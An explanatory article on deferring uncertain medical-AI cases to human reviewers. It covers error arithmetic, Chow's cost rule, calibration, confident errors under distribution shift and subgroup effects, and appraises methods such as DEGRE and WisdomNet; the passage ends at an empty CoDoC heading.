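# Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers: how deferral works in health care and which errors it misses

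## How deferral is meant to catch errors

Deferral divides decisions between an automated system and a person. The system decides the cases in which its output is very likely right, and a person decides the rest. Computer scientists also call this rejection or abstention and have studied it since the 1950s. In medicine, the system is usually a model trained on earlier patients' records or images to estimate a risk or name a finding. The person might be a radiologist or a dermatologist.

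Hospitals have two reasons to want such a system: to save labour and to improve safety. Abnormalities appear in 1% to 20% of chest X-rays, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal films. Software that could safely set those films aside would save much of that time. On safety, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) point out in *Second opinion needed* that a physician with a puzzling patient asks a colleague, and they want medical models to do something similar. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. The two goals conflict because every deferred case uses some of the labour that the hospital hoped to save.

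The human reviewer sees only the cases that the system sends. If the model makes a mistake but gives it a high confidence score, the system doesn't send the case, so the reviewer can't catch the error.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a model reads a patient's chest X-ray and outputs "no abnormality" along with a confidence score, a number the system uses to estimate how likely the output is to be right. This score is often the largest of the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. The system compares the score with a threshold that someone set beforehand. If the score reaches the threshold, the case is accepted, which means the output stands without human review and the patient is told that the X-ray was clear. If the score is below the threshold, the case is deferred to a radiologist, who decides it.

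Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, break such a system into a classifier, a scoring function and a threshold. It helps to distinguish these parts because each can fail separately. A mediocre classifier can be fairly safe if its scoring function is excellent, since most of its mistakes go to a human reviewer, while a better classifier may let more mistakes through if the few it makes get high confidence scores.

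*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to defer a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when sick and healthy patients overlap on the features the model has, so more training data would not separate them. A novel case resembles nothing in the training data. A patient whose organs lie in mirror image, an example from Kompa and colleagues, should get a low confidence score because the case is novel. Most standard classifiers do not measure novelty, which is one reason they can give wrong answers with high confidence.

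The phrase "human in the loop" can describe both deferral, in which people review only the uncertain cases, and workflows in which a person checks every output. Breast screening has examples of each. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and grouped them by the software's role. In some workflows, the software cleared low-risk examinations and no radiologist opened them. In others, at least one radiologist read every examination, while the software marked images, replaced a second reader or determined how many people would read each examination.

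A radiologist who reads every case may still go along with a wrong output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Training or a better display might help with that. Under deferral, neither can help catch errors in accepted cases, because no radiologist sees those cases.

### Counting what gets through

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, but it also lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. Hendrickx and colleagues note that both extremes are useless in practice, since a system that accepts nearly every case keeps nearly all its errors, and one that defers nearly every case decides hardly any.

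A silent error is a wrong output that the system accepts, so that nothing prompts a person to look at it. Since every case is either accepted or deferred, the total error rate is a weighted average:

**total error rate = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewer error rate**

The reviewer error rate here is the share of deferred cases that reviewers decide wrongly. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) gives a more general form of the same sum, in which a machine's mistake and a person's mistake can have different weights.

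In a hypothetical clinic with 10,000 cases, the model gets 300 (3%) wrong. The system defers 2,000 cases to human reviewers, including 240 of the 300 that the model got wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7,940 | 60 | 8,000 |
| Deferred | 1,760 | 240 | 2,000 |
| All | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 80%, and selective risk is 60 out of 8,000, or 0.75%. The reviewers correct 216 of the 240 wrong outputs they receive, leaving 24 uncorrected, and change 35 right outputs to wrong ones. That makes 59 errors in 2,000 deferred cases, a reviewer error rate of 2.95%. The formula gives an overall error rate of 0.8 × 0.75% + 0.2 × 2.95% = 1.19%, or 119 errors, of which 60 are silent.

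The clinic has removed 181 of 300 errors by having people review a fifth of the cases, which is a good result by most standards. The score was also effective at picking out wrong outputs for deferral. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) defines "rejection quality" as the ratio of wrong to right outputs among the deferred cases, divided by the same ratio among all cases. The clinic's rejection quality is about 4.4, compared with 1 for deferral at random.

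But even reviewers who never made a mistake would only reduce the total from 119 errors to 60. They would eliminate the 59 errors among the deferred cases, but they would never see the cases that contain the other 60. Those errors would not appear in the clinic's log, which would list 251 changed outputs among the 2,000 reviewed cases and nothing about the other 8,000.

The clinic could raise the threshold to send more cases to the reviewers, including some of the 60 silent errors, but this can increase the total number of errors. Say it defers another 1,000 cases, of which the model got 20 (2%) wrong without being flagged. If the reviewers keep their error rate of 2.95%, they will get about 30 of the 1,000 wrong. Silent errors fall from 60 to 40, but total errors rise from 119 to roughly 129 because the reviewers make more errors on these cases than the model did.

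Comparing two systems by selective risk alone can be misleading. A system with a selective risk of 1% and coverage of 50% lets through 50 silent errors per 10,000 cases, fewer than the clinic's 60, even though the clinic's selective risk is only 0.75%. Traub and colleagues therefore recommend judging a method as a whole by what they call generalized risk, the share of all cases that are both wrong and accepted. It equals coverage × selective risk, the first term of the formula, and is 0.6% for the clinic.

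Selective risk can also mislead when a disease is rare. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a program that clears everybody has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 1%, but it misses every sick patient. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, similarly warns that the high share of cleared patients who turn out healthy depends on how common the disease is, and can occur alongside poor detection of subtle abnormalities. A low selective risk therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many of the errors are false negatives, meaning patients with the disease whom the system cleared.

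### Chow's rule

So far the threshold has been a number that somebody picked. The researcher C. K. Chow worked out where it ought to go, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). (Chow had already derived the best classifier with a reject option in 1957, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) records.)

The derivation is short. Let p be the probability that the model's output for a given case is wrong. Accepting the output costs nothing if it is right and the price of an error if it is wrong, so on average it costs p × the cost of an error. Deferring costs one review. The total bill is the sum over all cases, and what the system does with one patient leaves the prices for the next patient as they were. The cheapest policy therefore takes the cheaper option every time:

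**defer when p × cost of an error > cost of a review**

The system should defer a case whenever p, the probability of an error, exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the system should defer when p is above 0.05, which corresponds to a confidence score below 0.95.

For a yes-or-no question, the rule defers when the probability of yes falls in a middle band. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a review a penalty of c, the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) answers yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no when it is below c, and defers in between. With c = 0.2, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The band narrows as c rises and closes at 0.5, because choosing the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time, so the expected penalty for answering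 is no higher than the penalty for a review.

Chow's rule allows some silent errors because it accepts any case whose chance of error is below a set limit. When the limit is 0.05, the system accepts cases with a 3% chance of error, and about three in every 100 of those will be wrong. A clinic that follows the rule perfectly has, in effect, decided that finding those three errors is not worth the effort of reviewing all 100 cases. Silent errors in a deferral system may therefore be ones the threshold was meant to allow, though they may also result from a malfunction.

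*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points out that reviews and errors may be measured in different units, so a clinic might have to weigh minutes of a radiologist's time against months of a patient's life. The paper also examines two approaches that don't require the clinic to make this comparison explicitly. The clinic can set a maximum selective risk (the average loss on accepted cases) and accept as many cases as that allows. Or it can fix the coverage (the share of cases accepted), for example because it has a limited number of radiologists, and minimize the selective risk. The paper proves that the best policy has the same form under all three approaches. The system accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and defers those above it, while cases exactly at the cut-off may be decided at random. A manager who sets the threshold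 by counting staff has therefore still implicitly weighed missed diagnoses against reviewers' time.

The rule also assigns every review the same fixed cost, but the real cost varies. Reviewers make mistakes, so if q is the probability that the reviewer gets this particular case wrong, deferral is worthwhile only when (p − q) × the cost of an error exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. If that time is treated as free, the rule becomes the one in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), which defers a case when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a holding cost for cases waiting in the reviewer's queue, so a review costs more on a busy day than on a quiet one.

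### When a miss costs far more than a review

In screening, a false negative can cost a life, and a false alarm usually costs an appointment. The rule needs only a small change to allow for this. Consider a patient whom the system might clear automatically, and let d be the probability that the patient has the disease. Clearing the patient costs d × the cost of a miss, on average. Sending the patient to a reviewer costs one review and nothing more, on the assumption that the reviewer finds the disease if it is there. So the system should

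**clear automatically only if d < cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss**

If a review costs 10 and a miss costs 20,000, the limit is a risk of 0.0005, or one in 2,000. At that risk, reviewing 2,000 patients costs 20,000 and prevents, on average, one miss, which would also cost 20,000.

If reviewers find the disease only 80% of the time, rather than every time as assumed above, each review is less useful and the limit rises to 0.000625. This is slightly perverse, because it justifies clearing more patients without review when reviewers are less accurate.

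The figure of 20,000 is a judgement, and doctors differ over such judgements. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The commonly recommended threshold of 10% implies that surgeons will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians surveyed in several countries gave reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. Disagreement on that scale would matter a good deal for automatic clearance. If the harm from a miss were valued at 100,000 instead of 20,000, the limit would fall to one in 10,000.

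### Why a probability of 0.0005 is hard to trust

The limit is useful only if a stated probability of 0.0005 really means one patient in 2,000. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Of the patients a calibrated model puts at 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the disease.

A model can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated. In the 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC, the standard measure of how well a model ranks the sick above the healthy. In the invented screening service, a patient with a true risk of 0.04 would then have a stated risk of 0.0004, just inside the limit. The system would clear that patient at an expected cost of 800 to save a review costing 10.

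Milder versions occur with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients. Their ranking scores were almost the same, 0.771 and 0.776. But the second model overestimated risk, and at the usual 20% threshold it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first. Such overestimation leads to overtreatment, while underestimation would leave some patients without treatment.

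Two common causes of poor calibration affect automatic clearance. One is overfitting, in which a model has learned random noise in its training data. Overfitting tends to push risk estimates to the extremes, so the estimates are too low for low-risk patients, the ones a system would clear. The other is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Disease rates vary between hospitals and over the years, and a model built where a disease is rare may well understate the risk where it is common. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule is no longer the best rule once the estimated probabilities contain errors, so it does not protect against either problem.

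Some deferral systems depend less on calibration. A clinic that wants to defer its 2,000 least certain cases needs only a score that ranks cases correctly. Even the cost-based rule needs accuracy only near the limit, because a patient at 5% goes to a reviewer and would also go at 15%. In this example, however, the limit is at the far end of the scale, where data are scarcest.

A service has to follow up thousands of the patients its model cleared to confirm that the risk of a missed case is low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the "rule of three": if none of n patients has an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3/n. To bring that upper end down to a limit of 0.0005, or one in 2,000, the service would have to follow up 6,000 cleared patients and find no missed cases. An acceptable model would usually fail this test. If the true risk were 0.0004,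 which is within the limit, 6,000 patients would include 2.4 with the disease on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 9%. A full calibration curve requires even more patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without, which would take 400,000 cleared patients at a risk of one in 2,000. No clinician examined these patients, so the service has to call them back or wait for them to fall ill to learn who has the disease.

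### What has to be true for deferral to work

Deferral rests on three assumptions, none of which the mathematics can supply.

For deferral to catch most errors, those errors have to come with low confidence scores. In the 10,000-case example, 240 of the 300 errors did. If the scores had been unrelated to correctness, the clinic would still have had 2,000 deferred cases to review, but they would have included only about 60 of the errors, and the other 240 would have gone unreviewed.

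Reviewers have to do well on the cases they are sent, which is harder than doing well in general. The model in the example gets 12% of the deferred cases wrong, four times its overall rate. If reviewers also got 12% of them wrong, the clinic would pay for 2,000 reviews and still have 300 errors. Reviewers may well struggle with the same cases as the model, since a blurred film or an ambiguous shadow can make both uncertain. Their accuracy also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, whose specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% by late morning. Some algorithms try to learn where the clinician is the better judge. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested the classic version on chest X-rays with readings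 from real radiologists, and it did no better than the model alone.

Someone also has to learn of the errors among accepted cases. Deferral tends to prevent this, because accepted cases skip the review that would normally reveal a wrong output. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* analyses a setting in which the system receives feedback only on cases sent to a person, and only after that person has finished. A clinic in this position can correct its model on deferred cases for years without learning anything about the rest. It can look for the missed errors by having people review an audit sample of accepted cases, chosen regardless of their confidence scores, but a small sample may contain none. If the clinic in the example drew 100 of its 8,000 accepted cases at random, the sample would have a 47% chance of including none of the 60 silent errors. A sample of 400 would turn up three on average, provided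 that the auditors recognised them.

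## Why medical image classifiers make confident mistakes

Deferral can catch an error only if it has a low confidence score. Before 2023, researchers had little evidence on how often errors get low scores when medical images come from a new hospital or show an unfamiliar form of disease. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) reports the first broad test. It defines a "silent failure" as a wrong output with a high confidence score, which becomes a silent error once a system accepts it.

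### The silent-failures experiment

The group trained classifiers on four collections of public images: close-up photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays, CT slices of lung nodules, and microscope images of cells. It then tested them on ordinary held-out images and under three kinds of distribution shift. For corruption shifts, the group changed the images' brightness, blurred or warped them, or added noise. For acquisition shifts, the test images came from a clinic, dataset or laboratory batch that was missing from the training data. For manifestation shifts, the disease took a form that was missing from the training data. For example, the group trained the skin classifier without any keratoses (rough, scaly patches), then tested it on telling benign keratoses from malignant ones.

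The study compared nine confidence scores. The simplest was the largest probability the classifier gave to any answer. Another was the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly. Three came from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and combines the results. The other four needed extra training, for example to teach an add-on network to predict whether the classifier is right.

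The group compared them using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They sorted the test images by confidence score, discarded them one at a time starting with the lowest, and recorded the error rate among the remaining images at each step. The AURC is the average of those error rates, so lower is better. The table gives the AURC in per cent for the largest-probability score, with the best result from any of the nine scores in brackets.

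| | No shift | Corruption | Acquisition | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.54 (0.54) | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.80 (0.79) | 49.3 (45.5) |
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 (14.4) | 18.6 (17.9) | 23.1 (22.1) | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 (4.0) | 8.2 (7.1) | – | 12.1 (11.5) |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 (7.5) | 55.6 (54.3) | 32.4 (31.8) | – |

The skin classifier went from about 0.5% to 49%, roughly what coin tosses would give, when it was tested on keratoses. Picking the best of the nine scores after the fact barely helps under any shift. It nearly halves the AURC on unshifted microscopy images, but that advantage almost disappears when the images are corrupted or come from a new batch.

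No score was reliably best, either. One of the trained scores beat all the others on skin images from a New York hospital but did poorly on images from Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout improved results for brightened images and worsened them for darkened ones. A hospital would have trouble choosing a score in advance because it doesn't know how its future images will differ from the training images.

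AURC is an imperfect measure because it mixes the classifier's accuracy with the quality of the score. It also counts a missed cancer the same as a false alarm, so readers can't tell from the 0.54% for skin lesions how many malignant ones were missed. And it gives a lot of weight to thresholds at which the system would accept very few cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, note that a newer measure from Traub and colleagues reduces that bias.

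### Malignant lesions that looked benign

To see what the confident mistakes looked like, Bungert and colleagues built a tool that plots images by the classifier's internal representation, so that images the classifier treats as similar sit close together. When they held out the New York hospital's images from the training data, some of its malignant lesions appeared deep inside the benign cluster. These lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones used in training. In a poster, they show one that the classifier called benign with a confidence score of 1.0, so no usable threshold would have sent it to a dermatologist.

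Brightening an image could have a similar effect, because it makes skin look smoother and reduces the contrast between a lung nodule and its background. The poster shows malignant lesions that the classifier first called malignant, with scores of 0.53 and 0.70, and then called benign, with scores of 0.99 and 1.00. In another example, the wrong answer had a score of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would have sent the case to a human reviewer.

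Whether an error went undetected could also depend on the choice of confidence score. The classifier called one benign lesion malignant with a top probability of 0.55, low enough for most thresholds to defer the case. One of the trained scores gave the same wrong output a confidence of 1.

The group concluded that, as of 2023, such systems were not reliable enough for clinical use. The classifiers it used, DenseNet and EfficientNet, are now old. But researchers working with other networks and data, before and since, have traced confident mistakes to several causes that would affect newer classifiers too.

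### Inputs far from the training data

Suppose a logistic model turns a measurement x into a probability of disease, σ(2x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 1 the probability is 0.88, and at x = 5 it is 0.99995. If every training patient had an x between −3 and 3, the training data contain no evidence about a patient at 5, yet the model gives that patient a higher score than anyone it was trained on. A stricter threshold would defer more patients without catching this one. At 0.999, the clinic would defer every patient between −3 and 3, where scores reach only 0.998, and still accept the model's answer for the patient at 5.

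Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks makes confident predictions on inputs very unlike its training data. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Far enough out in almost any direction, a single region continues forever. Farther out in that region, the gap between one class's raw score and the others keeps growing, and that class's probability approaches 1. The paper notes that a reject option can't detect these inputs because it relies only on the misleading score.

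The theorem shows that nothing in the standard design makes confidence fall as inputs become less like the training data. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel brightness is limited and no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Fixing the problem requires changing the network or its training. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give roughly equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, which also lowered confidence on unrelated real images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score becomes the highest far from the training data.

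### Misleading cues

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an image that looks ordinary. Doctors often drain fluid around the lung, called a pleural effusion, through a chest tube. If 90 of every 100 training X-rays with an effusion show a tube, and X-rays without an effusion rarely do, a classifier can do well by detecting tubes. It may then answer "no effusion" with high confidence for a new patient who has an effusion but no tube. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that these patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

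Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, found signs of something similar with collapsed lungs. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. DenseNet-121 outperformed ResNet-50 on X-rays from the first system but did worse on those from the second. Its AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.810, while ResNet-50's fell from 0.914 to 0.836. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced each output suggest why. The heat was concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of DenseNet's 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false alarms.

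The researchers think the network had learned to associate collapsed lungs with a location. In the training hospital, many collapsed lungs probably resulted from catheters that doctors had inserted on the right side. This explanation is plausible but rests on a few dozen heat maps. The test at the training hospital also had only 202 images, so the ranking of the two networks there is uncertain.

Raising the confidence threshold does little to catch errors caused by a misleading cue, because the cue produces both the wrong answer and the high confidence score. A higher threshold can even increase the error rate among accepted cases, by deferring patients whose images have no strong cue and keeping those whose images have the strongest.

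### Small groups behind a good average

If a cue fails for only a small group of patients, the overall error rate may hardly change. Jones and colleagues studied how deferral affects such groups, using five datasets that included chest X-rays with and without chest tubes or other devices. Average accuracy among accepted cases rose on all five as the researchers made the threshold for accepting a case stricter. But the worst-off group's accuracy fell on photographs labelled by hair colour, and on the chest X-rays it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a language task, accepting only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

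The explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence score if the output is right and minus the confidence score if it is wrong. The score starts at 0, equivalent to a coin toss, and has no upper limit. A confidence threshold of 1 accepts cases with a margin above 1, which are right, and cases with a margin below −1, which are wrong. An invented example has 10,000 patients in two groups. The margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for the large group of 9,500 and on −0.5 for the small group of 500.

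| | Right, no deferral | Accepted at threshold 1 | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Small group | 31% | 38% | 18% |
| All patients | 81% | 52% | 93% |

The new threshold improves the results in the bottom row, but more than four in five accepted outputs in the small group are now wrong. A manager who saw only the bottom row would miss this. Jones and colleagues proved that, for bell curves and a wider class of symmetric curves, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in any group that starts above 50% and lowers it in any group that starts below.

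Deferral tended to widen the gaps between groups, even where every group gained. The researchers compared each real system with an imaginary one that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong outputs but picked them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than the imaginary ones for the worst-off group.

Deferral can also treat groups unequally by sending a larger share of some groups' cases to reviewers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a model's uncertainty may be concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a confidence threshold defers the smallest subgroups most often. Patients in these groups wait longer and depend more on how good the reviewers are. In the invented example, the system both defers patients in the small group more often and is usually wrong about those it accepts.

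Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained networks to minimize the error of whichever group was doing worst, accuracy became similar across groups, and stricter confidence thresholds then improved it at comparable rates in all of them. However, the method requires a group label for each training patient, and a hospital may not have thought of the relevant group. For example, few hospitals label patients with an effusion by whether they have a chest tube.

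### Wrong labels

A classifier can also make confident mistakes because its training labels are wrong. Suppose the training data contains 100 malignant lesions of an unusual type, and doctors labelled 90 of them benign. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will call such a lesion benign with a confidence of 0.9. If the test labels are wrong at the same rate, 90% of these outputs will count as correct and the confidence score will look well calibrated. A threshold above 0.9 would defer these lesions, but the clinic could not tell from the data that it needs a threshold that high.

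Labels in large medical datasets are often rough. For their chest X-ray training set, Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of counting "uncertain" findings as present and findings that the label didn't mention as absent. An X-ray showing an effusion was therefore treated as a healthy example if its label didn't mention the effusion.

Mistakes may also be concentrated in one kind of patient or machine. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied breast density classifiers when 30% of the labels in one class were wrong for a subgroup of mammograms. According to the paper, choosing a threshold on biased labels can substantially affect one subgroup or all of them, depending on the mislabeled subgroup's size and how easily a network can tell it from the rest.

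Bad labels also complicate studies of confident errors. Bungert and colleagues found a skin lesion labeled malignant deep inside the benign cluster. They thought it might belong to a type rare in the training data or have the wrong label. If the label was wrong, the classifier had not made an error. Labels from more experts would help settle such cases.

### Calibration that fails among accepted cases

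A system can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the cases it accepts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, a classifier gives 500 a score of 0.80 and 500 a score of 0.98. These scores imply 400 correct answers in the first group and 490 in the second, or 890 in total. The classifier does get 890 right, but 440 are in the first group and 450 in the second. A clinic that accepts scores above 0.95 without human review would therefore expect 10 silent errors and get 50.

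Temperature scaling, a common method for correcting confidence scores, can make classifiers more confident in their mistakes. It divides the classifier's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. Engineers choose the constant so that the probabilities fit some test images. Zhang and colleagues fitted it at the first hospital system, where both networks' confidence had been too low, so the scaling pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. At the second, it hardly changed the average calibration error. The average confidence score on wrong outputs rose in all four combinations of network and disease, for example from 0.72 to 0.76 for ResNet and pleural effusion.

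The effect of this rescaling depends on how the clinic uses the score. Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling rarely changes the order of the cases, so a clinic that always defers its least certain 20% would usually defer the same patients as before. A clinic that defers every case scoring below 0.9 could miss errors it used to catch. With a constant of 0.75, a wrong output that used to score 0.88 now scores 0.934 and is not sent to a reviewer.

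A higher threshold can compensate for this sort of overconfidence if the scores still rank the cases properly. It helps little in the invented example, where outputs scored 0.98 are right 90% of the time and those scored 0.80 are right 88% of the time.

### A threshold reset in London

The NHS has tested how a threshold set on old images performs on new ones. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated Google's mammography system, which had found more cancers than the first human reader in a retrospective test on 115,973 women. In the winter of 2023–24 they ran it live at 12 London screening sites belonging to two services, without letting its outputs affect any woman's care. Its threshold determined which women it would recall for further tests, rather than which cases it would defer, but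 drifting scores cause the same problem for both kinds of threshold.

The team had set the threshold for each service using images from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the software was recalling more than twice as many women as the human first readers were, so the team reset the threshold.

| Recall rate | Software before | First reader before | Software after | First reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
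| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader. Service 1 just met it, and service 2 was still 5.3 points above.

Over eight years, the sites had acquired newer mammography machines, human readers had begun recalling a smaller share of patients, and the mix of patients had changed. In the retrospective data, one newer machine model had a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. The software still ranked breasts with cancer above healthy ones as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, so moving the threshold could help. A new threshold would not have helped the skin classifier when it was first given keratoses, because it could no longer rank cases reliably.

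The team used recall rates because it didn't yet know which women had cancer. This worked because the shift produced too many recalls, which staff can count within days. If the scores had drifted downwards, the software would have recalled fewer women, and a falling recall rate can mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers. To find out which, a service has to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In the UK that can take three years. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, so a small drift would have been hard to spot in either direction.

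Small groups are even harder to monitor. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage for any group, but their mixed-ethnicity group had only 21 women with cancer. They estimate that a proper test needs 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group.

### What newer methods improved

Since 2023, researchers have looked for scores that use more than the classifier's final probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis supports this approach, because only a score that changes the order of the cases can move errors from the accepted group to the deferred one. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) makes small, clinically plausible changes to a chest X-ray and measures how much the network's internal representation moves. The classifiers missed more disease in the images whose representations moved most, even though their confidence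 was high. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combines confidence with the distance between an image and the training data. Its experiments used only clean images from the same source as the training data, so they don't show that it detects shift.

The largest reported gains come from *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026), which trains three or five classifiers on the same task and averages their probabilities. A much smaller network then learns from held-out images to predict when the combined answer is wrong, using the largest average probability and the entropy of the averages. On twelve medical imaging benchmarks, DEGRE reduced the AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard group of classifiers.

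The number of silent errors fell much less in some of these tests. With five classifiers on a set of head CT scans, DEGRE deferred 6.67% of cases and got 92.86% of the accepted ones right. Those percentages fit a test set of 30 scans, with 28 accepted and two of those wrong. The standard method's percentages fit 25 accepted scans, also with two wrong, so DEGRE saved three reviews but let through the same number of errors. On a larger set of brain haemorrhage scans, its AURC was 81% lower, but silent errors fell only from about 49 to 43 per 1,000 scans. The target was 99% accuracy on accepted cases, and DEGRE reached 95.4%. The low AURC suggests that a somewhat stricter threshold would have caught many of the remaining errors.

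The source of some of the gain is also unclear. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy can be calculated from the largest probability, so the second network has only the one piece of information that the standard method uses. Nguyen Hong and colleagues acknowledge that distribution shift can harm their results. DEGRE sorts familiar images better but does not solve the worst problem from 2023.

### WisdomNet and the claim of zero errors

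In *WisdomNet*, Tran and Aygun (2026) make the much stronger claim that their classifier makes no errors while deferring only around 10% of cases. The method is older than DEGRE, since the journal version came out five years earlier, in 2021.

WisdomNet starts with an ordinary network that answers a yes-or-no question. After training it, the researchers collect the training examples it still gets wrong and relabel them "reject". They add a third output, the "conjugate neuron", with its connections set to zero so that at first it changes nothing. Then they train the network further on only the relabelled examples. They hope it will learn to reject similar cases, including some that the original network got right by luck.

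No accepted output was wrong on any of the five main test sets. The rule of three estimates how high the true error rate among accepted cases could still be. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The last column applies the rule to the accepted cases in each set.

| Test set | Cases | Original error rate | Deferred | Upper bound on selective risk |
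|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer records | 57 | 1.76% | 10.05% | 5.9% |
| Banknotes | 137 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Radar signals | 81 | 3.71% | 13.58% | 4.3% |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 1,991 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.16% |
| Cats and dogs | 400 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The only medical data used to test WisdomNet are breast-cancer records, each a list of 30 measurements rather than an image. The original network got one of the 57 records wrong. WisdomNet made no errors on the cases it didn't defer, but its true error rate on such cases could still be nearly 6%, more than three times the original network's error rate. The evidence on missed cancers is even weaker, because only patients with cancer count. If there were 20 of them and the system missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 15%.

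The results on the digit and pet images are better evidence. In both, the upper bound is well below the original error rate, so WisdomNet probably did remove most of the errors. This assumes the researchers decided when to stop the extra training without looking at the test results, but the paper gives no rule for stopping. Tran and Aygun say the network might reject everything if the extra training went on indefinitely, and might not learn enough if it ended too soon. If they tried several stopping points and reported one with no test errors, the rule of three would not apply.

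The paper also gives a proof that the extra training can reach zero error on the relabelled examples. But all those examples are labelled "reject", so a network that rejected every patient would also reach zero error on them.

WisdomNet works well only if the original network is already accurate. On one version of the banknote data, the share of deferred cases rose to as much as 50% when the original network's accuracy was below 91%. WisdomNet also works less well when there are more than two possible answers. With five digits to tell apart, it rejected over half the images when it had a single conjugate neuron and 9.8% when it had one per digit, but the share was much higher again with all ten digits.

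None of these tests involved a new hospital, a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease. WisdomNet learns to reject cases that resemble its past mistakes, but a malignant lesion that looks like a textbook benign one may not resemble any of them.

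## CoDoC: learning when the clinician is the better judge

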